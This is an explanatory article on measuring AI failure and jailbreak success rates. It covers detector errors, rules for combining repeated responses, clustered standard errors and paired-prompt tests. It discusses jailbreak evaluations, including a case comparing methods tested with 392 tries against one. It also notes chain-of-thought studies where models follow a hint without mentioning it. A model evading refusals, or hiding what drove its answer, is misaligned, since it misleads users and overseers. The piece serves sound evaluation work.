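# Measuring AI failure rates from repeated and paired probes when the detector makes mistakes

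## What does a reported failure rate measure?

A failure rate is the share of an AI system's responses that show some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a crime, insulting a user or inventing a legal citation. Evaluators use these rates to compare models or to check whether a safety fix worked. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) usually call the rate the "attack success rate". A single evaluation can produce thousands of responses, so evaluators usually have software, often a second language model, judge whether each one is a failure. The published rate therefore depends on how the system behaves, how evaluators combine the verdicts into one figure, and what mistakes the software makes.

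### From one prompt to one percentage

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 requests that a chatbot should refuse and sends each one ten times with the same wording. Each time a request is sent is one probe, and each probe gets one response, for a total of 2,000. A response is a failure if it meets the evaluator's written definition of an unwanted response.

The detector labels each response as a failure or not. It can be a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person. A flag is a verdict of "failure", whether or not it is correct.

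Each prompt now has ten verdicts, which the evaluator must reduce to one figure. The simplest is the share of the ten that the detector flagged. Other rules count a prompt as failed if it has at least one flag, or only if all ten verdicts are flags, and can give very different results from the same verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators in its best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to document the rule because the choice changes what they are measuring. The guide deals mostly with capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the point is arithmetical, so it applies to failures too.

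Last, the evaluator averages over the 200 prompts. The detector flagged 134 responses, so the average is 134 / 2,000, or 6.7%. This is the apparent rate, and it is the number that would go into print. The true rate, the share of responses that really are failures, is 4.5%:

| Prompts | Failures per prompt, out of 10 | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 182 | 0 | 0 |
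| **200** | | **90 of 2,000** |

Outside an invented example the evaluator would see the 6.7% and would not know the 4.5%.

### Why the same prompt gives different responses

Ten of the prompts each failed once and passed nine times, although their wording never changed. Most of this variation comes from how language models produce text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. That token is added to the input for the next step, so one early draw can change the rest of the response, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should remove the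 randomness.

A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers differed because computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), which a user cannot see or control. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

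Other users' traffic is one cause of changed answers, and reuse of stored computation is another. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, and answers still changed when the server reused stored computation from an earlier request. When this reuse was switched off, the answers repeated token for token.

The effect of this noise depends on the prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise should therefore have little effect on a request that the model almost always refuses in the same words. Systems that search the web or consult a database also vary because the retrieved material may differ between runs, a source of variation that Hydari and Iqbal class separately. Fixing the random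 draws does not prevent this, and when the material differs, the evaluator has not really repeated the probe.

It is therefore natural to give each prompt a probability instead of a verdict. The per-prompt failure probability, *p*, is the chance that one fresh response to that prompt is a failure, with the model and its settings held fixed. The average of *p* over the 200 prompts is the value the true rate would approach if the evaluator kept sampling.

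Ten responses give only a rough estimate of *p*. If the responses are independent, a prompt with *p* = 0.95 has about a 60% chance of failing all ten times (0.95¹⁰), and one with *p* = 0.1 has about a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰). So the eight prompts that failed every time in the sample may sometimes pass, and some of the 182 that had no failures may sometimes fail.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. Eight prompts account for 80 of the 90 failures above. If 90 different prompts had each failed once, the rate would still be 4.5%, but the system would be unreliable on nearly half of the requests instead of failing consistently on a few. NIST, the US standards agency, gave a real example from tests of correctness when it announced *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups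 of reasoning questions. Results on word problems about small tables were steadier for any given question, but varied more from question to question, than results on questions about whether arguments were logically valid.

Changing a model's sampling settings can change how much the probability of success varies across prompts without changing the average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and collected 49 responses for each prompt and combination. The share of single responses judged successful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

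### Truth against verdict

Every response in the invented evaluation falls into one of four cells, according to what it is and what the detector made of it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| **Not a failure** | 57 | 1,853 | 1,910 |
| **Total** | 134 | 1,866 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity, from the top row, is the share of true failures that the detector flags. The invented detector has a sensitivity of 0.85, which would be 76.5 of the 90 failures; the table rounds up to 77. Specificity, from the second row, is the share of non-failures that the detector leaves unflagged, here 1,853 of 1,910, or 0.97. Precision, from the first column, is the share of flagged responses that are true failures, here 77 of 134, or 57%. The other 43% are harmless, even though the detector flags only 3% of harmless responses, because harmless responses far outnumber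 failures.

In this setting, "positive" means failure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity and specificity the same way but use "positive" to mean a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the specificity in the table above. They estimate both from a calibration set, in which each response has both a detector verdict and a trusted label.

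Detectors can err mostly by missing failures or mostly by raising false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a language-model judge disagreed with human labels on 14 of 200 responses, and 13 of those were failures it had missed. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, a judge checked on 500 responses missed 3 failures and raised 43 false alarms. The two judges agreed with human labels at similar rates, 93% and 91%, so a reader could not tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of error each judge made more often.

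A judge's measured sensitivity also depends on how the checked responses were chosen. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had not. The judge caught 99 of the 112 failures in that sample, a sensitivity of 88%. But unflagged responses usually make up more than half of the data, so an evenly split sample underrepresents them and the failures the judge missed. If the judge flagged only one in ten responses in the full data, with the same error rates within each group, it would catch about 46% of failures. This kind of sampling does not distort precision, which depends only on the flagged responses.

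When failures are rare, a detector can be right nearly always and still be of little use. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports on a grader that made 5,000 decisions, on cases of which 2.9% were harmful according to human labels. Its precision was 0.231, so more than three quarters of its flags were wrong, and its sensitivity was 0.479, so it found fewer than half of the harmful cases. Those figures imply that it was right on about 94% of decisions, compared with 97% for a grader that never flagged anything.

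All of these comparisons take human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Sometimes people do agree almost completely. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that two annotators, who could see neither the model's name nor the automatic verdict, agreed on whether a response was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases, after two uncertain ratings were excluded.

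Other labels are much less reliable. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people judge each response against a written rule. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's label, which a language model had produced, 72.6% of the time, and the majority judgement matched it for 82.7% of responses. The two figures would be equal if the ten people always agreed, so the annotators also disagreed with each other. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) re-annotated the prompts in an existing safety data set, and 27.5% of them switched between safe and harmful. Those labels were for prompts, and responses may be easier or harder to judge. Still, a "false alarm" in a real two-by-two table can be a human error, and a measured sensitivity is strictly a rate of agreement with particular people applying a particular rubric.

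### Estimates and estimands

The 6.7% is an estimate. The quantity the evaluator wants it to approximate is the estimand, which the percentage alone doesn't identify. Chouldechova and colleagues say that an evaluator defines the estimand by specifying a criterion for what really counts as a failure, a population of requests, and the conditions of the test. In practice, the evaluation uses a detector in place of the criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the population, and a rule for combining verdicts completes the definition of the rate.

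In the paper's worked example, one jailbreak method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first method's success rate in the test was indisputably higher. That the first method is better is a stronger claim, which the paper considers sound if two conditions are met.

The first requirement for comparing two failure rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients were in the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The method with an 89% success rate had 392 chances at each prompt, while the method with a 31% success rate had one.

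The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each estimate measures its estimand. This condition can fail when the prompts are poor stand-ins for harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one jailbreak study. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's rules for one prompt, was borderline for seven and was plainly allowed for two. A high jailbreak success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety. The condition can also fail when a detector makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's, since two equally safe systems can then receive different rates. Confidence intervals describe only sampling variation, so collecting more data narrows the interval around the wrong value without fixing either problem.

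Even with a perfect detector, one score can estimate two different quantities. NIST distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. In the invented evaluation, 4.5% is the exact failure rate for the 2,000 responses. It is only an estimate for the 200 prompts, because another ten responses to each would give a somewhat different rate. It is a less certain estimate for all the requests of this kind that users might make, because most of the failures came from eight prompts, and another list of 200 might have contained three such prompts, or fifteen.

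A single response that people have checked and found to be a failure proves that the system can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt searches for such examples from their conditions, which apply when someone reports a failure rate and compares it with another.

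## How should several responses to one prompt become one verdict?

The rule for combining several verdicts on a prompt into one figure affects the failure rate even when every verdict is right. To isolate this effect, we assume for now that the detector flags every failure and nothing else.

### Four rules

Suppose the evaluator draws *k* independent responses to a single prompt with failure probability *p*. The last column of the table gives an example with *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5. C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *k*.

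| Rule | Score for the prompt | Expected score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Share of the *k* responses that fail | *p* | 30% |
| Any-of-*k* | 1 if at least one response fails, otherwise 0 | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | 83% |
| Majority | 1 if more than half fail, otherwise 0 | Sum of C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ over all *j* above *k*/2 | 16% |
| All-of-*k* | 1 if every response fails, otherwise 0 | *p*ᵏ | 0.2% |

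One response passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the any-of-*k* rule gives a failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The majority formula sums the probabilities of every failure count above half of *k*. When *k* is even, the evaluator also has to decide how to score a tie, which the "more than half" rule counts as a pass.

The mean suits questions about typical use. If the prompts resemble what users send, the mean is the chance that a user who asks once gets a failure.

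Any-of-*k* suits questions about a persistent adversary, who can ask repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. The right *k* is the number of tries such a person could make, so an any-of-*k* rate means little unless *k* is reported with it. Repeating the same wording only weakly imitates a real adversary, who would change the request after a refusal.

The majority rule shows whether a prompt fails more than half the time, so it misses less frequent failures. If every prompt in a test failed 30% of the time, the majority rate would approach zero as *k*, the number of responses per prompt, grew. It is therefore a poor rule for harms that matter even when they are uncommon.

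All-of-*k* identifies the prompts on which a model fails reliably. Developers can reproduce these failures on demand, and users cannot escape them by trying again. The share of prompts on which the model reliably behaves well is instead 100% minus the any-of-*k* failure rate, because this requires all *k* responses to be acceptable.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who test coding systems and agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools) score repeated attempts with two of these rules, but they count successes where safety researchers count failures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and introduced the estimator that is now standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Pass@k suits code because a programmer can run tests on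 every attempt and keep one that works.

A customer-service agent doesn't get a second chance after a failure, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

Converting these success rates to failure rates swaps "any" and "all". One minus pass^k is the any-of-*k* failure rate, and one minus pass@k is the all-of-*k* failure rate. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then a leading model, had a pass^8 of about 25% on retail tasks, so it failed at least once in eight attempts on about 75% of them.

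An evaluator could estimate any of these rates by drawing exactly *k* responses per prompt and applying the rule. That is right on average, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can be very noisy. They drew 200 samples per problem instead, for values of *k* up to 100, and used all of the samples. With *c* failures among *n* responses to a prompt, the estimates are:

- any-of-*k*: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
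- all-of-*k*: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The any-of-*k* estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* responses, taken from the *n*, that contain at least one failure. The all-of-*k* estimate is the share that contain only failures. If a prompt failed once in ten tries, its estimated any-of-5 rate is 50%, because half of the possible groups of five include the one failure. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) briefly proves this for pass@k. Each group of *k* is itself a fair sample of *k* responses, so the average over all groups has the same expected value as one such sample.

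Chen and colleagues show that skipping the counting and putting the observed share *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p* gives too low an answer for any-of-*k*. Suppose every prompt fails 5% of the time and the evaluator draws ten responses to each. The true any-of-10 rate is 40%, but this shortcut gives 28% on average. Most of the shortfall comes from prompts that failed once in the ten tries. The shortcut scores them as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, although each did fail within ten tries.

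For all-of-*k*, the shortcut is biased upwards. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it knowingly in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes, so it hardly separates models on difficult tasks. They preferred the biased estimate because it does separate them. They report a pass^20 of 17.6% for the model Kimi-K3, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts at only 68 tasks, or 13.4%.

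*Pass@K Policy Optimization* also proves that no unbiased estimate exists when *k* is larger than *n*. The expected value of anything computed from *n* responses is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, but 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ has degree *k*. An evaluator therefore cannot get an any-of-50 rate from ten responses per prompt without assuming something about how *p* varies between prompts.

All of these formulas also require that attempts do not affect one another. This is easy to arrange for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but harder for an agent, because an agent that deletes a customer's record on its first attempt faces a different task on its second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the estimators as valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones, and Li and colleagues reset the whole environment for each attempt. *ReliabilityBench*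 (2026) warns that dependence between runs often makes pass^k differ from the single-run rate raised to the power *k*.

The *n* in the formula must also be the number of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that instead use the number of test cases run on one program. A program that passes nine of its ten tests still counts as one attempt.

### Why the average does not settle the other rates

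For one prompt, *p* determines the score under every rule. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) therefore calls it "rather pointless" to report pass@k on a data set with a single problem. With many prompts, the evaluator averages many different curves, and the result depends on how the failures are spread across the prompts.

The table compares two extreme cases, both with a mean of 5%. It also includes the invented evaluation, in which 8 of 200 prompts failed all ten times, 10 failed once and 182 never failed.

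| Rule | Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 5% of prompts always fail, the rest never | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Any-of-10 | 40% | 5% | 9% |
| Majority of 10 | below 0.001% | 5% | 4% |
| All-of-10 | practically zero | 5% | 4% |

An adversary who tries each request ten times will succeed on two requests in five against the system in the first column. Retrying doesn't help against the system in the second column, because any request that works does so on the first try. A developer would also fix the two systems differently, since only the second has a list of bad prompts to work through.

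The invented evaluation is closer to the second case. Of its 200 prompts, eight failed on all ten tries and ten failed only once. The majority and all-of-10 rates are therefore both 4%, while the any-of-10 rate is 9%. For *k* from one to ten, the estimated any-of-*k* rate is (8 + *k*)/200, so it starts at 4.5% and rises by half a percentage point with each further try. The ten prompts that failed once account for all of this increase.

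The same thing happens with real systems. The three models below had nearly the same average in Li and colleagues' test, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The figures are converted from successes to failures, where a failure is an attempt that did not complete the task correctly.

| Model | Mean | Any-of-20 | All-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.8% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
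| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 54.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 42.6% | 86.6% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. Astra therefore looks best of the three models if one failure in 20 is too many, and worst if the user can keep retrying until something works. Its results were even closer to all-or-nothing on one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, where it succeeded on all three attempts exactly as often as it succeeded on at least one.

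A reader who has only two of the rates can still check whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at Yao and colleagues' retail tasks. If every task had a 61% chance of success, all eight attempts would have succeeded on only 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). Yao and colleagues observed 25%, so the chance of success must have varied widely from task to task.

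It is better to publish the number of failures for each prompt, because anyone can then compute all four rules for any *k* up to *n*. Even a coarse version of these counts helps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solved them on every run or only on some, and tests whether a change to the agent moved tasks into or out of the "every run" group.

### 392 tries against one

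Chouldechova and colleagues used the mismatched comparison mentioned earlier, 89% from 392 tries against 31% from one, as a case study. Both figures come from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method by collecting eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the response that looked most like a success, and a separate judge model evaluated only that one. For GCG, they generated and judged one response per prompt.

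Picking one response out of 392 with a scoring model differs slightly from any-of-392. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per combination, the difference was modest, so they treat the 89% as an any-of-392 rate. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The number of tries could therefore produce a gap of this size even if the new method were no better than GCG on any single try. This doesn't show that the new method is worse than GCG, and they don't claim that it is. They suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well.

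They also used the rerun to check the original paper's claim that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. On the 13B model, the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose, although the single-try rate stayed near 20% at most temperatures. Some prompts had become less likely to succeed and others slightly more likely, and these changes affect the any-of-49 rate very unequally. A prompt whose chance per try drops from 60% to 40% is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 tries, while one that rises from zero to 2% per try goes from no chance to 63%. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B version, where the single-try rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

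Chen and colleagues had found the same effect in code generation. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 when they scored a single attempt and 0.8 when they scored the best of 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. An evaluator who tunes the settings to maximise an any-of-*k* rate may therefore leave the single-try rate unchanged or even lower it.

The third part of the case study concerns the baseline in a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The comparison counted a method as successful on a request if any of roughly 50 tries succeeded, but it tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model,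 and most of the others were below 60%.

These percentages alone don't support strong conclusions, because the two teams used different judges and the list of requests includes the political ones described earlier, some of which a model is free to answer. The rates also don't measure how easy it is to jailbreak a current system, since all the models in the case study belong to the Llama 2 family, released in 2023. They are enough to show that a method tested with 50 tries needs a baseline with 50 tries, and this holds for any system whose responses vary.

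Two rates are comparable when they come from equal numbers of tries, but the ranking can still depend on that number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Augmentation did worse than ADV-LLM on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. How quickly a method gains from more tries depends on how widely its success probability varies across prompts. Feng and colleagues also use that variation to predict success rates for far more tries than they made.

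Readers can't always tell which rule a paper uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used for two different calculations. Suppose a researcher has two rewordings of every request, and each rewording works on a different half of the requests. The success rate is 100% if a request counts when either rewording works, but 50% if the researcher calculates a rate for each rewording and reports the better one. Both rates generally rise with the number of options tried, so that number belongs next to the percentage.

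### What are ten repeats worth as evidence?

The invented evaluation has 2,000 responses but only 200 prompts, so its estimate may be less precise than the number of responses suggests. A pollster who asks 200 people the same question ten times each has still polled only 200 people. The ten responses to one prompt are independent in the sense the formulas above require, because once *p* is fixed, one response does not affect the next. But they all share the same unknown *p*, so as evidence about requests in general, they cover only one request.

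In the invented data, 80 of the 90 failures came from prompts where all ten responses failed. After seeing one response to such a prompt, the evaluator would have learned little from the other nine.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-prompt correlation, *r*. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt has the same *p*, then *r* is 0. If each prompt either always fails or never does, *r* is 1. With *m* responses to each prompt, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

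design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

In the invented evaluation, *m* is 10 and *r* is about 0.89, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.89, or about 9. Dividing 2,000 by 9 gives roughly 220. The 2,000 responses therefore provide about as much information on the overall rate as single responses to 220 different prompts would, only slightly more than the 200 prompts used.

The same correction applies to the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from chance. The usual formula for a percentage treats all responses as independent and gives 0.46 percentage points here. A clustered standard error allows for correlation between responses to the same prompt. It adds a term to the usual calculation for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and this term is positive when both responses lie on the same side of the overall average. When all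 prompts have equally many responses, a simpler method gives almost the same answer. It divides the standard deviation of the 200 prompts' failure rates by the square root of 200. The result is 1.39 points, three times the naive figure. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of 4.5%, widens from 3.6–5.4% to 1.8–7.2%.

Evaluators can meet a factor of three in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that properly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. Anthropic recommends, in its summary of the 2024 paper, clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the evaluator drew separately. This is usually the prompt, but it can be larger. If the 200 prompts were made by filling ten topics into each of 20 templates, the template would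 be the safer unit, and there could be even less independent evidence.

Repeats also add more information for some models than for others on the same test. Li and colleagues recorded 10,140 attempts per model. Their standard errors imply that these gave as much information as about 1,020 independent attempts for Kimi-K3, but only about 590 for GPT-6 Astra, whose outcomes on a given task hardly varied. The corresponding values of *r* are about 0.47 and 0.85. An evaluator therefore can't simply apply a design effect from someone else's study to another model.

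The wide interval is for an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the 200 prompts. If the evaluator only wants to know how the system behaves on those prompts, differences between them are no longer a source of error, and the standard error falls to about 0.16 points. The naive standard error of 0.46 is too small for the first purpose and too large for the second.

### More prompts or more repeats?

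Li and colleagues write the variance of an average over *M* prompts as the sum of two parts, divided by *M*. The first part is the variance of *p* between prompts. The second is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, the noise left in each prompt's measured rate after *m* responses. More responses per prompt shrink only the second part, while more prompts shrink both. The table shows the formula's results for the invented evaluation if any new prompts resemble the old ones.

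| Design | Responses | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 response each | 200 | 1.47 |
| 200 prompts, 10 responses each | 2,000 | 1.39 |
| 400 prompts, 5 responses each | 2,000 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 response each | 2,000 | 0.46 |

Increasing the responses per prompt from one to ten required 1,800 extra probes and reduced the standard error from 1.47 to 1.39. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 1.38. An evaluator estimating a mean failure rate over a broad class of requests should therefore generally spend the budget on new prompts.

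The calculation changes when prompts are expensive. A good test prompt may need one expert to write it and another to check it, whereas an extra response costs almost nothing. If a new prompt costs as much as *C* responses, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest with √(*C* × (1 − *r*)/*r*) responses per prompt. With *C* = 50, that is two or three responses for the invented *r* of 0.89, and seven or eight for Kimi-K3's 0.47. A small pilot, with a few responses to each of several dozen prompts, gives a rough value of *r*.

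The other rules require repeats. An any-of-10 rate needs at least ten responses to each prompt, however many prompts there are, and so does a count of the prompts that fail every time. Repeats are also needed to tell whether a fix worked on a particular prompt. If the prompt used to fail one time in ten, a single pass after the fix is weak evidence, because the prompt would have passed nine times in ten anyway.

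The interval of 1.8–7.2% is also less reliable when there are few prompts, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items but understate the uncertainty on small ones. The invented evaluation has 200 prompts, and eight of them supply most of the failures, so its interval is only a rough guide. Sending those eight prompts another hundred times would not make the interval more reliable.

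## How do two versions of a prompt become one failure judgement?

Some failures appear only when you compare responses. For example, a medical chatbot might recommend a scan for a male patient but not for a female patient with the same symptoms. Either answer might be reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the patient's gender changed the advice. Evaluators look for such failures by sending two matched versions of a prompt and comparing the responses. As in the last section, we assume that the detector reads each response correctly.

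One common design changes a single attribute of the prompt that should not affect the answer, and counts a changed answer as a failure. For example, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, after removing questions in which gender was clinically relevant.

Another design is to ask a question and its reverse, and count a failure if the model gives the same answer to both. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. It also answered no to the reverse question in 126 of 200 responses, contradicting its first answer. A model that gets both questions wrong passes this check, because its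 two wrong answers are consistent.

The third design compares a prompt with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Researchers use it to study chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In these studies, a model fails when it follows the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. Following the hint alone does not count as a failure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured this failure in 12 models.

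### Gross flips and the net shift

Suppose each of the 200 requests in the invented evaluation mentions that the user is a teacher, and the evaluator writes a second version that says "nurse" instead. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the chatbot should refuse both. One response to each version gives 200 pairs:

| | Nurse version fails | Nurse version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher version fails** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
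| **Teacher version passes** | 12 | 179 | 191 |
| **Total** | 19 | 181 | 200 |

The gross flip rate is the share of pairs whose outcome changed in either direction, here (12 + 2) / 200, or 7%. The net shift is the share that changed in one direction minus the share that changed in the other, here (12 − 2) / 200, or 5 percentage points. It always equals the difference between the two versions' failure rates, here 9.5% and 4.5%.

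If seven pairs had changed in each direction, the gross flip rate would still be 7%, but the net shift would be zero. That chatbot would be erratic without favouring nurses. Publishing only the two failure rates would hide the erratic behaviour, while publishing only the flip rate would leave readers unable to tell it from favouritism.

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether chance could explain a net shift. It leaves out the 186 pairs with the same outcome twice, because they contain no information about which version fails more often. That leaves 14 discordant pairs, meaning pairs with different outcomes. If the user's job made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 fair tosses is

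2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × 106 / 16,384 ≈ 1.3%

This is fairly good evidence that the nurse version fails more often. When there are many discordant pairs, a common shortcut is to divide the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here the result is 10² / 14, or about 7.1. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time.

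Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the evaluator had used two unrelated sets of 200 requests, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be about 2.5 points. With pairs it is 1.8 points, because requests that fail in both versions no longer add to the uncertainty.

The test requires one pair per prompt. An evaluator with ten responses to each version of 200 prompts cannot enter them as 2,000 pairs, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. A better method is to calculate the difference between the two failure shares for each prompt, then use those 200 differences to calculate the standard error of the net shift, as the last section did with the 200 failure rates.

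### Two draws from the same prompt can disagree

Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two separate responses disagree if exactly one is the usual answer, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. An evaluator who drew one response to each version of a prompt could therefore report an 18% flip rate for an edit that had no effect. The net shift would be close to zero, since these flips are equally likely in either direction, but many studies of paired prompts report only flips.

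Reversed questions have the same problem. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and is asked each one once, its answers will contradict each other in 18% of pairs, because this happens when exactly one answer is right.

The noise floor is the flip rate between two sets of responses to an unchanged prompt, and a real effect should exceed it. Evaluators who have already repeated each prompt can calculate the floor without new data. In the invented evaluation, 190 of the 200 prompts gave the same outcome all ten times, so none of their pairs of responses disagree. The other ten prompts each failed once, so nine of the 45 possible pairs for each prompt disagree, or 20%. The average over all 200 prompts is 1%, or two flips in 200 pairs.

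The 14 flips between the teacher and nurse versions are well above that floor. If the chatbot instead gave one answer 90% of the time and the other 10% on every request, the floor would be 36 flips, and 14 would not be evidence of an effect.

Drawing several responses per version and taking the majority answer lowers the flip rate from noise. For a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, that rate falls from 18% with one response per version to 5.4% with three and 1.7% with five. This doesn't help when the model is evenly split on a prompt, because two majority answers will disagree half the time however many responses the evaluator draws. Taking the majority also hides real changes. If an edit lowers the chance of a yes from 95% to 85%, the majority answer will almost always stay the same.

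Yang and colleagues tested edits against the noise floor by comparing full sets of answers rather than majorities. They drew ten responses to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, then measured how far apart the two sets were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Even two sets of responses to the same prompt will usually differ a little, so the researchers needed to know how much difference to expect from chance. For each case, they pooled the 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, and measured the divergence again. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the average divergence was as large as the original average.

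Cases with 20 identical answers contribute nothing to this test, much as concordant pairs contribute nothing to McNemar's test. In some of the tests, only seven of the 100 cases were informative.

### Did the attribute change the answer, or did the edit?

An edit can shift the output by more than the noise floor and still show little about the attribute's effect. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and language models often react to harmless changes in wording. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit has this problem, so its effect should be compared with that of a paraphrase that changes the text by the same amount but keeps the meaning.

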